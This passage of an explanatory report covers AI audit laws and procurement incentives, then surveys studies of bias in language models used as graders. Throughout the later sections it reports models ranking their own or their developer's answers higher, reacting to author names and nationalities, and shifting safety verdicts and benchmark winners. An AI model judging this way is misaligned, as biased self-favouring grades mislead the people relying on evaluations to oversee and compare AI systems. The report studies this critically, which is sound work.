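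California's law has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), someone who had an important role in the work under audit cannot join the audit team within 12 months of leaving the audited company. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there later still has a reason to please the company. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting the independence rules.

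Registration could become a misleading sign of quality. Auditors must tell the state about their methods and any certificates they hold, but the law does not require them to pass an examination before registering. They must show their registration number in all advertising for the audits it covers. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but it will be on the state's website, so a buyer who sees only the advertisement will miss it.

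Under the independence rules, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may hope that a favourable report will bring more work next year. A buyer reading such a report has reason to check who else pays the auditor and whether the auditor has ever published an unfavourable finding.

### Three reasons to choose a known vendor

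If a city chooses a famous company's chatbot over a little-known one's, the name may have affected how the staff saw the demonstration, or they may have sensibly relied on the company's record. They may also have wanted someone to blame. Johnson and colleagues interviewed a procurement specialist who negotiated over whether the vendor would pay if somebody sued the city for bias. A large company may be better able to pay, which is a good reason to prefer it, but that doesn't show its chatbot is less biased.

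Staff who want to avoid blame may choose a product they believe is worse. In an invented example, an official thinks a famous company's system has a 10% chance of a serious fault and an unknown company's system has an 8% chance. If the famous system fails, everyone blames the company, and the official's personal loss is 1 unit. If the unknown system fails, people ask why the official chose it, and the loss is 5 units. The expected loss is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for the famous system and 0.08 × 5 = 0.40 for the unknown one, so the official picks the famous system without overestimating its quality.

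Interviews may not reveal which reason was decisive, because few officials would admit to protecting themselves and some may not know that the name influenced them. Purchase records do not distinguish the three reasons either, because all of them lead to the same purchase. If the city keeps its original estimates, comparing them with later results is more informative. Estimates that prove too high for famous vendors suggest that their reputation is undeserved. If the estimates are accurate but staff often choose the system they rated lower, something other than perceived quality is affecting the decision.

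An experiment could separate the reasons better. Researchers could give purchasing staff identical proposals under different vendors' names and ask them to estimate quality as well as make a choice. They could then tell half the staff that an insurer would cover any lawsuit and that nobody would hold them personally responsible for a failure. If the famous name affected choices much less in that group while quality estimates stayed the same, fear of blame would be a likely explanation. If the name raised scores for something staff could check in the proposal, such as whether it included a training schedule, that would point to bias.

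## Language models as reviewers that are told who made the system

Researchers can put different developers' names on thousands of identical texts and have language models grade them, which is much faster than doing the same with purchasing staff. The results do not show how people behave, because a model's reaction to a company's name comes from its training. In the literary-style experiment that gave people and models the same task, the names influenced the models more than the people.

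The results still matter to non-experts because language models now do much of the grading that human raters used to do. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes this as standard practice for open-ended tasks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that having people review thousands of medical scenarios would cost too much and take too long. A buyer who compares two chatbots' published scores may therefore be relying on a language-model reviewer without knowing it, and any bias in the reviewer will affect the scores.

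A language model reviewing AI systems can favour a developer because of the developer's name or because the system's answers resemble the reviewer's own. Hiding the name can prevent only the first bias.

### Swapped names on blog posts and code

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for ten titles. Each model then rated all 30 posts and chose the best one for each title. It did this with no names on the posts, with the true names, and with two different sets of false names. The table shows how often each model chose its own post, depending on the name the post carried. A dash means the paper's text gives no clear figure.

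| Reviewer and author | No name | "ChatGPT" | "Claude" | "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | – | 25.8% |
| Claude | 46.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | – | 51.4% | 11.3% |

When the posts had no names, each model chose its own nearly half the time, compared with a third for an even split. Gemini chose its own posts 51% of the time when they carried Claude's name, but only 11% of the time when they carried Gemini's. ChatGPT and Claude gave Gemini's posts 7% to 12% of their votes without names, but with the true names, ChatGPT gave them 1.3% and Claude gave them none.

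The votes cannot show how much of this was a penalty for Gemini's name, because the competing posts changed names too. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, for example, ChatGPT's carried Claude's, which may have won them extra votes. Ratings moved by at most 12 percentage points, while votes moved by up to 50. This is to be expected if the posts were of similar quality, since a small change in ratings can then change which post comes first. Ratings of informativeness changed most, while ratings of conciseness, which is easier to check, hardly changed. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only ten titles and no margins of error, but a drop from 45% to 11% is large enough to take seriously.

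Other models do not show these preferences. In a small 2026 test of code review, three openly available models read 63 short programs, each in a correct version and a version with one bug. Apart from the bug, only a line naming the AI system that had supposedly submitted the code varied. Each model could accept the code or send it for testing. Its instructions gave the time lost as three minutes for testing and two hours for accepting a bug.

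Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was, on average, about 12% likely to accept code with no name attached. Meaningless names raised this by 8 percentage points and "Claude Opus 4.6" raised it by 19, while names from Qwen's own family led to the lowest acceptance of any names. Any developer's name made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b less likely to accept code, but OpenAI's names reduced its acceptance the least. The three reviewers did not share a ranking of developers, and none consistently favoured models from its own country.

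At least some of the reaction to names had nothing to do with evidence about the author, although reacting to a name could be reasonable here. At those costs, accepting code is the better choice only if the chance of a bug is below 3/120, or 2.5%, so a reviewer that finds no bug might sensibly consider the author's record. That record is the same in every language, but when Qwen's instructions were in Polish and the code was unchanged, Claude's name raised the probability of acceptance by only 3 percentage points, and meaningless names lowered it by 2.

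### Statements attributed to a Chinese author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models react to the nationality of a statement's source. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the statement had no stated source. In the others, it was attributed to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models by name.

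When no source was stated, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of reviewer and author. It fell in all four models when they were told the author was "a person from China". Agreement fell most in DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese, by 6.2 points across all topics. On international politics, it fell by 24.4 points in DeepSeek, 14.2 in Grok 2 and 2.6 in o3-mini.

DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle. Grok 2 similarly gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale think the models judged each statement against the views expected of its author, which they distinguish from hostility to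 a nationality. The examples fit this explanation, as does the absence of a visible anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics. The researchers also think developers may have trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects.

Attributing a statement to an unspecified language model changed average agreement by less than one point for each reviewer. But DeepSeek rated its agreement with another statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% without a source and 0% when the researchers attributed the statement to DeepSeek itself, again because it contradicted Chinese policy. Here the reviewer seems to have applied a stereotype about a country to a model made there. The ratings measured agreement, though, and a reviewer can disagree with a statement and still consider it well written. Average agreement was also already above 90% without a source, so naming one could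 lower it much more than raise it.

In a University of Zurich release, Spitale concludes that language models are "useful assistants, but never judges". This is broader than the experiment supports, since the models agreed closely when they did not know the source. A narrower conclusion is that reviewers should not see the source, although hiding it would not stop models from preferring their own answers.

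### Preference for a model's own answers without names

Ansari and colleagues measured that preference with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question from best to worst without seeing which model had written each one.

A model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best. The researchers therefore kept the answer fixed and compared reviewers:

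rank bias = average rank from the seven other reviewers − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A model's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If it places its answer third and the others place it 4.5th on average, the bias is 1.5. All eight models had a positive bias, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 1.22 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

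Counting how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's would have given a different picture of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other reviewers also tended to rank that answer first, and its bias was 0.97, which is below average. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors' answers, but that was still slightly higher than the other reviewers ranked it.

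Part of the measured bias of 1.22 places is a side effect of ranking. A reviewer that moves its own answer up by *a* places pushes the other seven answers down by *a* places in total, or *a*/7 each on average. If all eight reviewers do this, the measured bias is *a* + *a*/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a preference of about 1.07 places.

For 200 of the questions, the researchers also had the models rank the same answers with the authors' names showing. The average bias fell by about 8%, from 1.24 to 1.15 places (a reduction of 0.094, 95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). Most of the preference must therefore come from something in the answers, and hiding the names as a safeguard would not have reduced it.

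This result does not necessarily contradict the blog-post experiment, in which Claude chose its own posts more often when it saw the true names, because the two studies measure different things. The medical study's measure, rank bias, does not change when a reputation affects all reviewers equally. Suppose Gemini ranks its own answer third and every other reviewer ranks it fourth. If showing Gemini's name lowers the answer one place with every reviewer, the ranks become fourth and fifth, and the bias is still 1. The medical result therefore does not rule out a general penalty for a developer's name.

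The models may prefer their own answers because of the writing style or because they agree with the medical opinions in them. A model that considers one drug the best treatment will recommend it and then give high ranks to answers that recommend it. The model may be right, and doctors have not yet finished checking the answers. Length does not explain the preference well. Reviewers generally ranked longer answers higher, but the models showed less bias towards their own answers when these were longer than usual.

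Models may also favour answers from other models by the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 places towards answers from the same family, but this includes each model's preference for its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that judge outputs involving images, separates self-preference from preference for the rest of the family. Among models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 pairings of a reviewer with a different model showed a positive preference. If each pairing were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that models favour others in their family.

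### When the bias almost disappears

Petrova and Burden, who work for Prolific, found almost no bias of this kind. They tested how 24 models behave under pressure, for example when a user insists on being told that a bad business plan is sound. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5. To check whether it favoured Anthropic's models, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same conversations.

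Claude scored Anthropic's models 0.34 points higher than other models, GPT-5.2 scored them 0.39 points higher, and Gemini scored them 0.35 points higher. After Petrova and Burden adjusted for how generously each reviewer used the scale, only 0.01 points of same-developer bias remained. Claude most likely gave the Anthropic models higher scores because they did better by the standards all three reviewers were using.

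The medical study only partly conflicts with this. It also collected scores from 0 to 5, and Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers only 0.02 points higher than the other reviewers did. Claude's bias appeared mainly when it had to rank eight answers without ties. OpenAI's models had the two largest rank biases, and Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found the company's models are the most popular reviewers in medical AI benchmarking. Petrova and Burden report their 0.01 figure only for Claude, so their result is good evidence about one reviewer and one scoring method, but not about language-model reviewers in general.

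A reviewer's bias towards models from its own developer can change a verdict about safety. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and tested whether four models noticed that they lacked information. Models from the same four developers then judged the replies. After adjustment for each reviewer's general leniency, GPT-5.5 was about 10 percentage points more likely to approve a reply if GPT-5.5 had written it. Excluding the reviewer from each model's own developer changed which model appeared safest.

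The evidence for a same-developer effect across the whole panel is limited. Afrasyab compared the true pairing of reviewers and models with every other possible pairing and found p = 0.04, the lowest value possible with only 24 pairings. All four reviewers were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, who approved 52% of a sample of replies, while the reviewers approved 66% to 84%. Using other developers' models as reviewers would not correct an error that all the models share.

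The choice of reviewer can also change which model wins a benchmark. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest overall when GPT-5.4 was the reviewer, but Qwen3.5-397B did when the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. The conversations and grading criteria were the same each time. This does not prove that GPT-5.4 was biased, since reviewers can also differ in what they rate as a good answer. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 ranked first with all three reviewers.

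### Separating a name from a familiar style

Researchers can measure a reviewer's reaction to a name by changing only the name on a text. If they instead remove the name and compare different reviewers, they measure preference for the text itself, but cannot tell whether a reviewer likes the style, shares the author's opinions or makes the same mistakes. A reviewer that cannot solve a maths problem, for example, may approve a wrong solution regardless of who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that several reviewers' apparent preference for their own output shrank sharply with a corrected baseline.

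*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removes recognisable style altogether by having ten models judge sets of requirements for a story. Language models, including the reviewers themselves, had chosen the requirements from a shared list instead of writing them. Without labels, the models no longer preferred their own selections. But labels created a bias even without a familiar style to prefer. A selection's score rose when the researchers labelled it as the reviewer's own and fell when they labelled it as another model's, whoever had really made it.

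That makes it more surprising that names slightly reduced the bias in the medical study. One possible reason is that a label such as "your own" is unambiguous, whereas a reviewer can recognize its own name only if it has information about which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that some models lack this information when researchers reach them through the developer's programming interface instead of the public website. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were. The newer models in the medical study may not have had this problem.

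Lehr and colleagues used the confusion by assigning identities to the models. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot that a hospital was considering. The description of the chatbot included the model it ran on but none of its answers. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told that it is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
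| GPT-4o, told that it is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

A one-line change to GPT-4o's instructions turned a lead of 0.16 points for GPT into a lead of 0.55 for Gemini. Neither style nor the developers' records can explain this, because there was no text to judge and the records were the same in both cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. Even under its true identity, it rated the GPT-based chatbot and the Gemini-based one about equally safe (3.90 and 3.84). In repeats of six of these experiments, instructions to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

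An organisation that uses language-model reviewers therefore needs more than one safeguard. Using reviewers from several developers reduces the effect of each one's preference for its own answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol moves its answer up by 2.94 places and seven other reviewers are neutral, the answer's average rank improves by 2.94/8, or about 0.37 places. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share, such as the penalty for Gemini's name in the blog-post experiment, so the organisation also has to hide the names.
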